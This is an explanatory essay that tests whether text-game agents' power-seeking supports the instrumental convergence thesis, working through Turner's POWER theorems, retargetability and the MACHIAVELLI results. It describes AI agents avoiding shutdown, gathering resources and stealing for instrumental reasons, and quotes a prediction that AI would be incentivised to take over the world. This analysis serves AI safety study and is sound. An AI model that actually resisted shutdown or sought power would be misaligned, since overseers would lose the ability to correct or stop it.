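# Does power-seeking by reward-trained game agents support the instrumental convergence thesis?

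## The thesis, the games and the question

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that many kinds of agent are likely to pursue certain means, such as power, because those means help with a wide range of final goals. For example, money would help both a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to collect stamps. The thesis matters in AI safety because it gives a reason to think that an AI system with a harmless goal might gather resources or resist shutdown, even if nobody gave it either aim.

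For years the case for the instrumental convergence thesis rested almost entirely on argument. Then researchers trained agents to score points in text adventure games, and these agents ended up with far more money, influence and physical power than agents that picked their moves at random. This result appears to fit the thesis, but it would look much the same if the games awarded points for getting rich.

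### Final goals and means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a set of "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, which he also used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. An unplugged robot can't win any more games, so a robot that takes whatever actions lead to the most wins will act to stay plugged in. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he noted that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors, and concluded that it would develop a subgoal of getting more money, by robbing banks if necessary.

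Winning at chess is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal. The robot pursues money only because it leads to more wins, and would stop pursuing it if money no longer helped it win.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis the wording that later papers quote. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, packed two claims into one sentence. There is a claim about usefulness, that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers a claim about behaviour, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The inference needs the agent to find out, somehow, that the useful thing is useful, and Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to manage this. (For the game agents discussed below, trial and error does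 that job.)

His list of such things has five entries: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. It doesn't include power itself. Later writers tend to treat the entries as examples of power, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If power means that, it is almost true by definition that power is useful for most goals. There is more to test in the claim that particular things, such as coins or political allies, help with most goals in a particular world.

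Bostrom differs a little from Omohundro. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. His example is that most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also allows more exceptions. An agent with no easy way of acquiring resources may not gain enough to justify the effort, and an agent that arrives late may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. But his wording varies, and just before the formal statement he writes "almost any" final goal, which is much stronger than "a wide range". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises three notions of instrumental convergence that differ in strength, so it matters which of them a piece of evidence is supposed to support.

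Final and instrumental goals are easy to tell apart in an imaginary robot, but hard to tell apart from the outside. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, says that the book never defines final goals, and proposes that they are the goals that everything else an agent does is tailored towards. An agent's behaviour often isn't enough to show which goals those are. Bostrom's own example is human survival. People go to great lengths to stay alive, which helps with most projects, but they also value their lives for their own sake, so watching them look both ways before crossing the road gives little evidence about how strong the purely instrumental reason is. Money in a game raises much the same difficulty.

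### How an agent learns to play

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by letting it act and giving it numerical feedback. The kind of game at issue here is the choice-based text game, a computerised relative of the "choose your own adventure" book. The player reads a short scene, picks from a menu, and reads the scene that follows. An invented example:

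> The harbourmaster has gone to lunch and left her strongbox open on the desk. There must be a whole season's docking fees in it.
>
> 1. Fill your pockets.
> 2. Close the lid and wait for her to come back.
> 3. Slip out of the side door and look for work on the quay.

The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the text of the scene. An *action* is one of the three options. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that in the games researchers have used, the same option in the same scene always leads to the same next scene. After each action the agent receives a number called the *reward*, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns those numbers to states or events. Here the reward is the points the game awards, and most scenes award none.

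A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: given this scene, take that option. To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and the standard one, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on until the story ends. The *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With γ = 0.99, an ending worth 10 points that lies 15 steps ahead adds about 8.6 to the current return, and the same ending 17 steps ahead adds about 8.4. With γ = 0, the agent counts only r₀. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected return. Training pushes the agent's policy toward an optimal one, usually over many playthroughs, but isn't guaranteed to reach it.

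Suppose the game awards nothing for robbing the harbourmaster, but the stolen money is the only way to pay for something that leads to the 10-point ending. An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer the theft, but for an agent with γ = 0.99 the theft raises the return by about 8.6, so enough training should teach it to steal the money even though its reward function doesn't reward having money. If the reward function stands in for the final goal, as it usually does when people apply the thesis to reinforcement learning, this is a small-scale version of Omohundro's chess robot.

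In this setting, Turner and colleagues proved that when an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorem concerns optimal policies, but the game agents follow policies learned in training, which may not be optimal.

### Looking for the behaviour

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Several years later, Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the conceptual case for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence still weak. She found some demonstrations in toy environments, as well as language models whose answers expressed a willingness to acquire resources, but she pointed out that a model might give such answers merely because its training data contained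 similar text.

More recent evidence from language models is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. At 16 points they gave it the same 76 tasks and had a second model judge whether its answers contained reasoning associated with, for example, evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of such answers was 25.0% before preference tuning and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

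The early rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of it came during preference tuning, before reinforcement learning began, and the further rise to the peak amounts to six tasks out of 76. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The final drop below the starting level is better supported, since two statistical tests on the paired answers back it. That drop is awkward for a simple version of the thesis, on which more optimisation brings more power-seeking. But the tasks measure what a model writes about imagined situations, and the reward in this kind of training comes from automatic checks on things like mathematics and code, where taking over a server wouldn't help much. Alparslan and colleagues themselves treat the thesis as conditional on circumstances.

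Text games come closer to the situation Omohundro described. The agent acts over a long stretch, its early choices open or close later ones, and researchers know exactly what earns points. The main collection is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 134 choice-based games with more than 572,000 scenes between them. Besides points and achievements, the scenes carry labels for several kinds of wrongdoing and for four kinds of power: physical power, money, effect on other people's well-being, and social influence. An agent's score from those four labels is its *annotated power*.

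Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of ten games, with points as the only reward. These *reward-only agents* lost nothing for causing harm or gaining power. The researchers added up the power labels over the scenes that each agent visited and scored the total against the average for random play, the *random baseline*, which they set to 100. The reward-only agents averaged about 164.

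### Three ways to reach the same score

A score in that region has at least three possible explanations, which the harbour story can illustrate. Suppose that in each of three versions of the game, a random player gets through 50 scenes and collects 50 units of annotated power, which counts as a score of 100.

In one version, the agent earns points only for reaching an island where the last chapter takes place, and it must own a ship to get there. The trained agent takes well-paid jobs, buys the ship and hires a crew. The scenes in which it does so have high labels for money and influence but award no points. This is *instrumental power*, which raises the agent's score only because it helps the agent reach something else that the game rewards.

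Another version has no island, but it has an achievement called Richest in the Harbour, which gives points to any player whose fortune passes a certain size. The trained agent takes the same jobs and buys the same ship, because the ship counts towards the fortune. Here the power is *directly rewarded*, meaning that the game gives points for having it. The reward function is enough to explain the agent's behaviour, without a theory of convergent means.

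The remaining version has neither the island nor the achievement. Its points are spread over the late chapters, and a careless player dies in a tavern brawl long before reaching them. The trained agent learns to stay out of the tavern. It makes no more effort to gain money or influence than the random player does, and its average scene has the same amount of annotated power, but it visits more scenes, and the labels add up. The high score is a by-product of the way the total is taken. Something like this could happen in the real games, some of which contain loops that make a playthrough longer or shorter, as Mujtaba and colleagues noticed when they mapped their agents' paths. (Staying alive is on Bostrom's list, so the longer story might count as evidence of a sort. It would be evidence about survival, whereas the number is supposed to be about power.)

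| Player | What earns points | Scenes visited | Annotated power collected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in all three versions | Irrelevant to its choices | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Trained, with the island | Reaching the last chapter | 50 | 80 | 160 |
| Trained, with the achievement | Being rich | 50 | 80 | 160 |
| Trained, with the tavern | Reaching late chapters | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The three trained agents get the same score, but that score would mean something different for the thesis in each case. In the island case, power was useful to an agent whose reward function didn't include it, though this is one reward function in one game and Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of them. In the achievement case, wealth was part of the goal from the start, much as survival is for people. In the tavern case, the agent had no particular tendency to gain power.

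Real games can also combine these cases. If the player needs a ship to reach the ending, the designer may well add an achievement for buying it, so that the purchase raises the return in both ways. Counting the scenes in the agent's play is enough to identify the tavern case, but watching the play won't separate the other two. An agent that needs the ship and one rewarded for its fortune can make the same choices in the same order, because they differ in where the game awards points.

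## What the theorem about optimal policies proves

Turner and colleagues got around the difficulty of telling instrumental power from directly rewarded power by holding the environment fixed, varying the reward function, and asking which actions are optimal for more reward functions than their alternatives are. An action's lead in this comparison isn't due to one designer's scoring.

"Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" proves that, under certain conditions, optimal policies tend to choose actions that keep options open. Turner and colleagues presented the result at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 as the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do. The theorems cover avoiding shutdown, with some qualifications, but not acquiring money, so they prove less than the title suggests.

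### A world without points

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, possibly with some chance involved. Turner and colleagues begin with the states and the moves between them and leave the rewards blank. Their running example has eight states. The agent begins at a start state, to which it can never return, and has three exits to choose from:

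- The middle exit leads to a dead end, which the agent can't leave.
- The left exit leads through a hall to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 as long as it likes, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1.
- The right exit leads through a hall to two rooms, R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either of them, or go back and forth.

This model has no time limit. An agent in the dead end stays there forever and collects the dead end's reward, whatever that turns out to be, at every step.

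The theory describes what an agent can do, without mentioning rewards, by using the *visit distribution* of a policy. This lists how much time the agent spends in each state under that policy, with a visit t steps from now counted as γᵗ. Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent is in L1. If it stays, L1 gets a weight of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If it alternates between the two rooms, L1 gets 4/3 and L2 gets 2/3. The return is the sum of each state's weight times its reward. If the reward per visit is 0.3 in L1 and 0.9 in L2, staying returns 0.6 and alternating returns 1.0, so alternating is better.

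The weights depend only on the layout of the world, and the rewards come in at the last step. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore lists the agent's options there, whatever its reward function. Turner and colleagues count only policies that always make the same choice in the same state. The dead end has one option, L1 has two, and R1 has three: stay, alternate, or move to R2 and remain there. Alternating between R1 and R2 can never be the single best plan, because an agent that settles in the room with the higher reward does at least as well. Turner and colleagues call such plans *dominated* and can leave them out of their theorems.

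### POWER as an average

Turner and colleagues write their measure of power in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday word. The POWER of a state is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, R(s) is its reward for state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the return from s of a policy that is optimal for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front turns a discounted sum into something like an average reward per step, which keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

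The average requires a probability distribution over reward functions. In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward r at every step. Its return after the current step is r(γ + γ² + …), or rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

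From R1, the best plan is to settle in whichever of the two rooms gives more reward. After the same cancellation, the value of R1 is the larger of two uniform draws, which is 2/3 on average. The extra room therefore adds 1/6 to the value expected before the rewards are drawn.

The POWER of L1 is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls as future reward counts for more. An agent in L1 can also visit L2, but if L2 gives more reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

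| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | Stay, or visit L2 and come back | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| R1 | Stay, or settle in R2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares two actions in one situation and doesn't describe a trait of the agent. In his informal guide to the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner asks whether a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money has gained power. He thinks the question is ill-posed, because the clown sought POWER by taking the money and then gave it up by burning it. For the same reason, he doesn't expect optimal agents to hoard POWER indefinitely.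 Most will at some point spend it, as people spend money, to get what their reward function rewards.

The measure also credits the agent with anything the best possible policy could achieve, even if the agent has no way of finding that policy. Some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues point out this oddity themselves, and in an appendix they define a variant that averages over the policies an agent would actually come up with.

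A more serious difficulty is that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If that distribution contains only a function that gives reward solely in the dead end, no state has more POWER than the dead end. Since dead ends are ideal for some goals, the claim that they are bad for most goals requires a precise sense in which the exceptions are a minority.

### What "most reward functions" means

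There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting within small families. Each family, called the *orbit* of a reward function, contains every version of that function made by shuffling which states get which rewards. For example, a reward function that assigns 1 to one of eight states and 0 to the rest has an orbit with eight members, one for each state that could get the 1.

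For γ strictly between 0 and 1, whether going left or right at the start is better depends on where the 1 is. If it is in the left hall (L1 or L2), left is optimal and right isn't. If it is in the right hall (R1 or R2), the reverse is true. If it is in the start state or the dead end, the two directions are equally good. Each direction is therefore better in the same number of cases, and the other two cases are ties.

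By the paper's definition, going right is nevertheless optimal "for most reward functions" in this comparison. The definition requires that in *every* orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. It ignores members that favour neither. "Most" can therefore apply even when equal numbers favour right and left.

In some orbits, right is optimal for strictly more reward functions than left. Consider a reward function that gives -1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. If the penalty is in L1, an agent that goes left will incur it repeatedly, because it can't stay in L2. If the penalty is in R1, an agent that goes right can stay in R2 and never incur it. Penalties in the two halls cancel out, so right is optimal more often across the orbit. The theorems include an additional clause that, when it applies, rules out the reverse claim ("left is optimal for most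 reward functions"). This means that right is optimal strictly more often in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all of them.

The proof that right never loses rests on a swap. Exchange the rewards of the left hall and the right hall, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, and leave the start and the dead end alone. Call the original reward function R and the swapped one R′. Everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, though not the other way round, since the agent can settle in R2 but not in L2. Suppose that R makes left strictly better than right. Then the best returns line up like this:

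right under R′ ≥ left under R > right under R ≥ left under R′

The first step holds because an agent going right under R′ can copy the best left-hand plan under R, room for room, and collect the same rewards. The middle step is the supposition that R favours left. The last step holds because any left-hand plan under R′ has a right-hand counterpart under R with the same rewards. So whenever a reward function favours left, its swapped partner favours right. Both belong to the same orbit, and different reward functions have different partners because swapping twice restores the original. Each reward function in the orbit that favours left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours right.

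The same argument works for distributions over reward functions, which the theory needs for comparing POWER. An orbit then contains the shuffled versions of a distribution. With independent uniform rewards, shuffling changes nothing and the orbit has only one member, so right is at least as likely to be optimal as left, without the qualifier "most". However, the results compare only two things at a time. The distributions that give the dead end less POWER than L1 may differ from those that give L1 less POWER than R1, so the results don't establish a ranking of all three that holds for most distributions.

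### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 states the general result. An agent in some state can take action *a* or action *b*, and *a* offers everything that *b* does and perhaps more. In the exact sense, there has to be a swap of states, like the one above, that turns every visit distribution available after *b* into one available after *a*. Each half of the conclusion then needs a further condition:

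- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking *b*, then *a* seeks at least as much POWER as *b*, for most distributions over reward functions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *b* only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects), then *a* is optimal for most reward functions, as compared with *b*.

The condition in the second item ensures that the swap does not change the value of other exits. In the eight-state example, the swap does not change the dead end's reward, so the middle exit keeps the same value. If the middle exit also led into R1, the swap would change its value, and the chain of inequalities would no longer determine which exit is optimal.

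Both conclusions hold for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If *a* also offers a plan that *b* can't match and that is the single best plan for some reward function, the additional clause applies for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The paper's example is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

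Turner and colleagues describe the symmetry that the proposition requires as hard to satisfy. The swap has to match the two branches step for step, including their timing. If the hall on the right were one room longer than the hall on the left, the copy would fail, even though the right would still have more places to settle.

### Larger sets of long-run outcomes

Theorem 6.13 doesn't require the step-for-step matching, but it applies only to agents that care solely about their *average* reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). That average depends on how the agent divides its time in the long run, so the length of the hall doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues call such a division a *recurrent state distribution*; the term used here is "long-run outcome." Leaving aside dominated ones, the long-run outcomes in the example are the dead end, L1, an even split between L1 and L2, R1, and R2.

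The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, again by way of a swap, and neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes that matter. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal outcome. If the larger set also contains something worthwhile beyond the copy, the same is not true of the smaller set.

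Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent could also stay for ever somewhere else, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up outside the given state. If there is a third such place, the reverse claim is false. The dead end is an example of such a state. In the orbit of the reward function that gives 1 in one state and 0 in the others, only one placement of the 1 makes it optimal to end up in the dead end. Four placements (L1, L2, R1 and R2) make it optimal to end up elsewhere. The remaining three are ties, because the agent passes through the start and the halls only once, and a reward received once adds nothing to an average over unlimited time.

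Turner's guide uses noughts and crosses to make the same point about a game that ends. The agent plays against a fixed opponent, and once the game ends it stays on the final board. In one position, every move but one ends the game at once, and the remaining move can lead to five different final boards. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution and the agent cares a great deal about the future, the move that prolongs the game has a 50% chance of being optimal, against 10% for each of the others. It has this advantage because it can lead to more final boards, and the calculation ignores which of those boards are wins.

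The paper's larger example is Pac-Man, a video game in which the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so that a reward function can assign any number to any screen. They consider a position where going left means running into a ghost. Death puts the player in a "game over" state, which shows the final screen and which the player can never leave. The other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes that the player can't reach by going left. By corollary 6.14, when policies are judged by average reward, it is optimal not to go left under most reward functions.

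The conclusion covers only immediate death in that spot. Since the final screen is part of the state, dying in another corridor ten moves later is a different outcome, and it belongs to the large set where the theorem shows optimal policies tend to end up. Turner and colleagues therefore claim only that optimal policies tend to avoid dying *immediately*. The same argument applies again in each new position, as long as enough other outcomes remain in reach.

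The corollary also bears on shutdown, the case that worries people in AI safety. By itself, it only implies that an agent tends not to stay in a given state forever. A robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room will tend not to do so, but it may well roll across that spot. If the model represents shutdown as a state without exits, however, entering it means staying there. So, for agents that maximise average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown whenever other long-run outcomes are available.

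That conclusion depends on how the model treats shutdown. If an engineer might switch the robot back on, shutdown isn't permanent, and the argument needs reworking. The model also assumes that a switched-off agent collects the reward of the "off" state forever, so being off is compared with every other outcome on equal terms and is unlikely to be the best of so many.

The chance that a dead end is optimal depends on how many alternatives there are. The definition of "most" guarantees only half of each orbit, and Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with more symmetries yields a stronger tendency. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up that also extends the theory to agents that aren't optimal, shows that it does. In a toy example, the guaranteed minimum share of reward functions for which it is optimal to avoid the dead end rises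 from half to three-quarters. The follow-up also raises the possibility that only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, though that figure is an illustration rather than a calculated result.

The theorem applies only to average reward, but trained agents usually discount the future at least a little. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the corresponding result for optimality to future work.

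### When POWER is a detour

Appendix B of the paper shows that optimal policies need not tend to seek POWER, even though POWER means being able to do well on many reward functions. The theorems are therefore not tautologies, though they might look like them.

In the counterexample, an agent can go north or north-east. Going north leaves three long-run outcomes in reach, and going north-east leaves only two of those three. With rewards drawn uniformly and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws, and the north-eastern state has 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER, yet it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and going north-east is optimal for the rest.

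Each of the three outcomes is the best one equally often. When the best outcome is the one that only the northern route offers, the agent should go north. The rest of the time, the agent wants one of the other two outcomes and going north takes it out of its way. (With γ = 1, the paper takes the limit of what is optimal as γ approaches 1, so a delay can still break a tie between routes to the same outcome.)

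The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how well the agent could do, while the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal ignores how much better that action is. Theorem 6.13 therefore describes where optimal agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn against reading it as a claim about how they get there. The link between the measures is most reliable when two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The same action then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

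### Resources, designers and other limits

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. Resources don't appear in these theorems, and the conjecture comes from the paper's discussion, where they write that they are extrapolating from their results. They also say that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER take power away from others.

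The gap comes from a choice that also makes the theory general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in earlier formal work, assumed that what an agent values depends on resources. Turner considered that a big assumption and dropped it. But a model made only of states and moves can't represent a coin as a separate object. In a review posted beneath Turner's guide, John Wentworth objected that such models treat the whole world as a single lump, which makes it hard to talk about resources, several agents competing for them, or the world having parts. He contrasted this with a strategy game, where units and buildings come and go but a few resource counts decide what anyone can do in the long run. He thought an explanation of convergence should pick out features like those resource counts, and Turner agreed.

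The theory could still cover money in a particular game if someone showed that money there satisfies the conditions. In the case of the harbourmaster's strongbox, suppose the contents of the player's purse are part of the state. For proposition 6.9 to favour taking the money, every future that could follow from leaving it would need a counterpart that could follow from taking it. That might hold if the money only adds things to buy. But if the theft also brings guards who prevent a peaceful career on the quay, that future may have no counterpart, in which case the proposition doesn't apply. The labels on a scene in a text game show that it involves money, but not which of these situations the player is in.

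Equal counting is another limit. Within an orbit every shuffled reward function counts the same, and the authors note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Shuffling also destroys whatever sense a reward function made. A shuffled Pac-Man score attaches its points to an arbitrary collection of screens, which no designer would do on purpose. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good reward functions, and reply that it may still be hard to write one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Perhaps so, but that is a separate claim about designers, and the count doesn't support it. (Philosophers have pressed related objections about how far the theorem reaches.)

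This limits what we can predict about the text games from the theorem. Each game has one reward function, which its designer chose, often with the plot in mind. If that function were drawn at random from its orbit, we would have some reason to expect an optimal agent to keep its options open wherever the theorem's conditions hold. Since it wasn't, the designer may have attached the points to outcomes that power helps an agent reach or, just as easily, to acts of self-sacrifice.

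The remaining limits are more technical. The theorems apply to environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, whereas in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the situation. Theorem 6.13 requires exact copies of sets of outcomes, which irregular randomness can rule out, and "almost similar" sets aren't enough. The most important of these limits is that the theorems describe only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

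### Turner's later reservations

Turner himself at first drew strong conclusions from the theory. In the introduction to his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that he had proved instrumental convergence under reasonably broad conditions. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. To the suggestion that people could just turn off a misbehaving AI, he replied that the vast majority of objectives would assign a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown.

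The reply about shutdown is fairly close to what the theorems prove, provided that the AI actually optimises its objective and cannot leave the shutdown state. The prediction about taking over the world goes well beyond the theorems because it involves resources and other agents.

But a year later, on 16 May 2023, he added a note to the top of his guide calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). He said the guide painted a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his later argument that reward is not the optimisation target. He said the follow-up work treated reward functions more realistically. By October 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the original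 paper, so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what training produces, though he remained proud of the mathematics.

He objects that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal and concern the policies that serve it best. In training, though, a reward strengthens whatever the agent has just been doing. The resulting agent has habits that earned reward in the situations it met, and it needn't be searching for the policy with the highest possible return.

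Suppose the optimal way to reach the island is to rob the harbourmaster, but honest work on the quay also gets the agent there a few scenes later. An agent that happens to find work in its early playthroughs will receive the points for reaching the island, which will make it more likely to look for work next time. It may never try robbery often enough to learn that it is quicker. The theorem would still be true of that game, even though the agent had learned to work honestly.

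## From optimal policies to trained agents

Two later results are meant to extend the theory to trained agents, whose policies may not be optimal. One replaces optimality with a weaker condition on how an agent's decisions depend on its rewards, and the other allows for the possibility that the agent learns a goal that differs from its reward function.

### Retargetable decisions

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli treat decision-making as a procedure that takes adjustable settings and produces a probability for each possible outcome. For a perfect planner, the settings might be its reward function. For an agent that learns, the procedure is the whole training process. Researchers supply a reward function, and training produces a policy that leads to some outcomes more often than others.

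For two sets of outcomes A and B, the procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some shuffle of the settings turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The pairing argument for optimal policies then also applies here, so in every orbit at least as many settings make B more likely than A as the reverse.

That argument doesn't require the agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli's example reduces Pac-Man to three possible endings: a nearby ghost kills him, or he escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The last four columns of the table give the chance that Pac-Man survives under four ways of choosing an ending.

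| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choose the best | Choose the worst | Choose at random among those worth 3 or more | Choose at random among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

An agent that chooses the best ending dies in two of the six cases, as does one that chooses the worst. An agent that settles for anything worth at least 3 is never more likely to die than to survive, though in four cases the chances are equal. An agent that chooses at random survives two times in three. All four tend to survive in the sense of the theorem, because two of the three endings involve surviving. An agent that ran into the ghost whatever the endings were worth would not be retargetable, so the theorem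 wouldn't cover it.

The *n-fold* version quantifies the tendency. It requires n shuffles that each turn every setting favouring A into one favouring B, with no two of the resulting settings the same. At least n times as many settings in the orbit then favour B as favour A, so B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

For the agent that chooses the best ending, n is 2. One shuffle swaps the values of ghost and cherry, and the other swaps ghost and apple. Together they turn the first two rows of the table, where the ghost is best, into the other four. The guaranteed share is therefore two-thirds, which is also the actual share here.

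### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room holds a key, which the player needs to get out. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward that depends only on what the player carries at the end, with a fixed number of points for each kind of item. They ask whether changing those point values could make training produce an agent that leaves the first room.

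They conclude that changing the items' values couldn't get DQN, a learning method from 2015, to leave the room. Other researchers had reported that DQN scored zero in this game, so it never picked up the key. An agent that never picks up an item gets no reward throughout training, however many points a sword or an amulet is worth, so it learns the same behaviour under all of these reward functions.

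A method that can explore three more rooms is different. If it produces an agent that stays in the first room, Turner and Tadepalli reason, the key must be worth more than the sword that the agent could have fetched from outside. Swapping the two values sends the agent after the sword. (The extra rooms also let the agent finish with a key and a sword together. That beats either item alone if both have positive value, so an agent that discovered the combination would leave in any case.)

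Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for an idealised agent that always ends with the best possible inventory, at least three times as many settings in each orbit favour leaving the first room as favour staying, because three of the four kinds of item lie outside it. They think Go-Explore, an exploration method that solved the game, is probably much more retargetable than DQN.

Turner and Tadepalli didn't train any agents to test these claims. They inferred the claim about DQN from published scores and reasoned from the game's map to their claims about better explorers. They also speculate more generally that tendencies to seek power should strengthen as algorithms improve, since algorithms are often more impressive because designers can direct them to more kinds of outcome.

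The argument makes a negative result in text games hard to interpret. If a trained agent leaves the harbourmaster's strongbox alone, money may be useless in the story, or the agent may never have got far enough to learn what money buys.

### Random endings and random clicks

The random chooser in the table has a counterpart in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that randomly picks one of the screens a player could see after 1,000 steps and follows a plan that leads there. Far more of those screens require leaving the first room than don't, because the score, inventory and player's location can vary more outside it. This agent therefore tends to leave the room under every reward function, so it satisfies the theorem even though its choices don't depend on reward.

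The agent does need to know how to reach the screen it has picked, which someone pressing random buttons doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. Suppose that there were five opening moves and all but climbing down the ladder were fatal. Someone pressing random buttons would survive the first move one time in five. The agent that picks a random screen would nearly always climb down, because that is the way to nearly every screen.

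The random baseline in the text games picks at random among the options on the menu. The theorem compares how one decision procedure behaves across shuffled versions of a reward function, so it doesn't predict that a trained agent will score above this baseline. That would be a comparison between two decision procedures under a single reward function.

A capable agent with no interest in points could beat the baseline by steering towards randomly chosen endings, if most endings lay beyond scenes with high power labels. A trained agent could also score below the baseline without contradicting the theorem, because the game's one reward function might belong to the minority that favours giving up power.

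### Why reward need not be the goal

Retargetability requires only that the reward function affect what training produces. It doesn't specify what the trained agent aims at, if anything. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) addresses this question.

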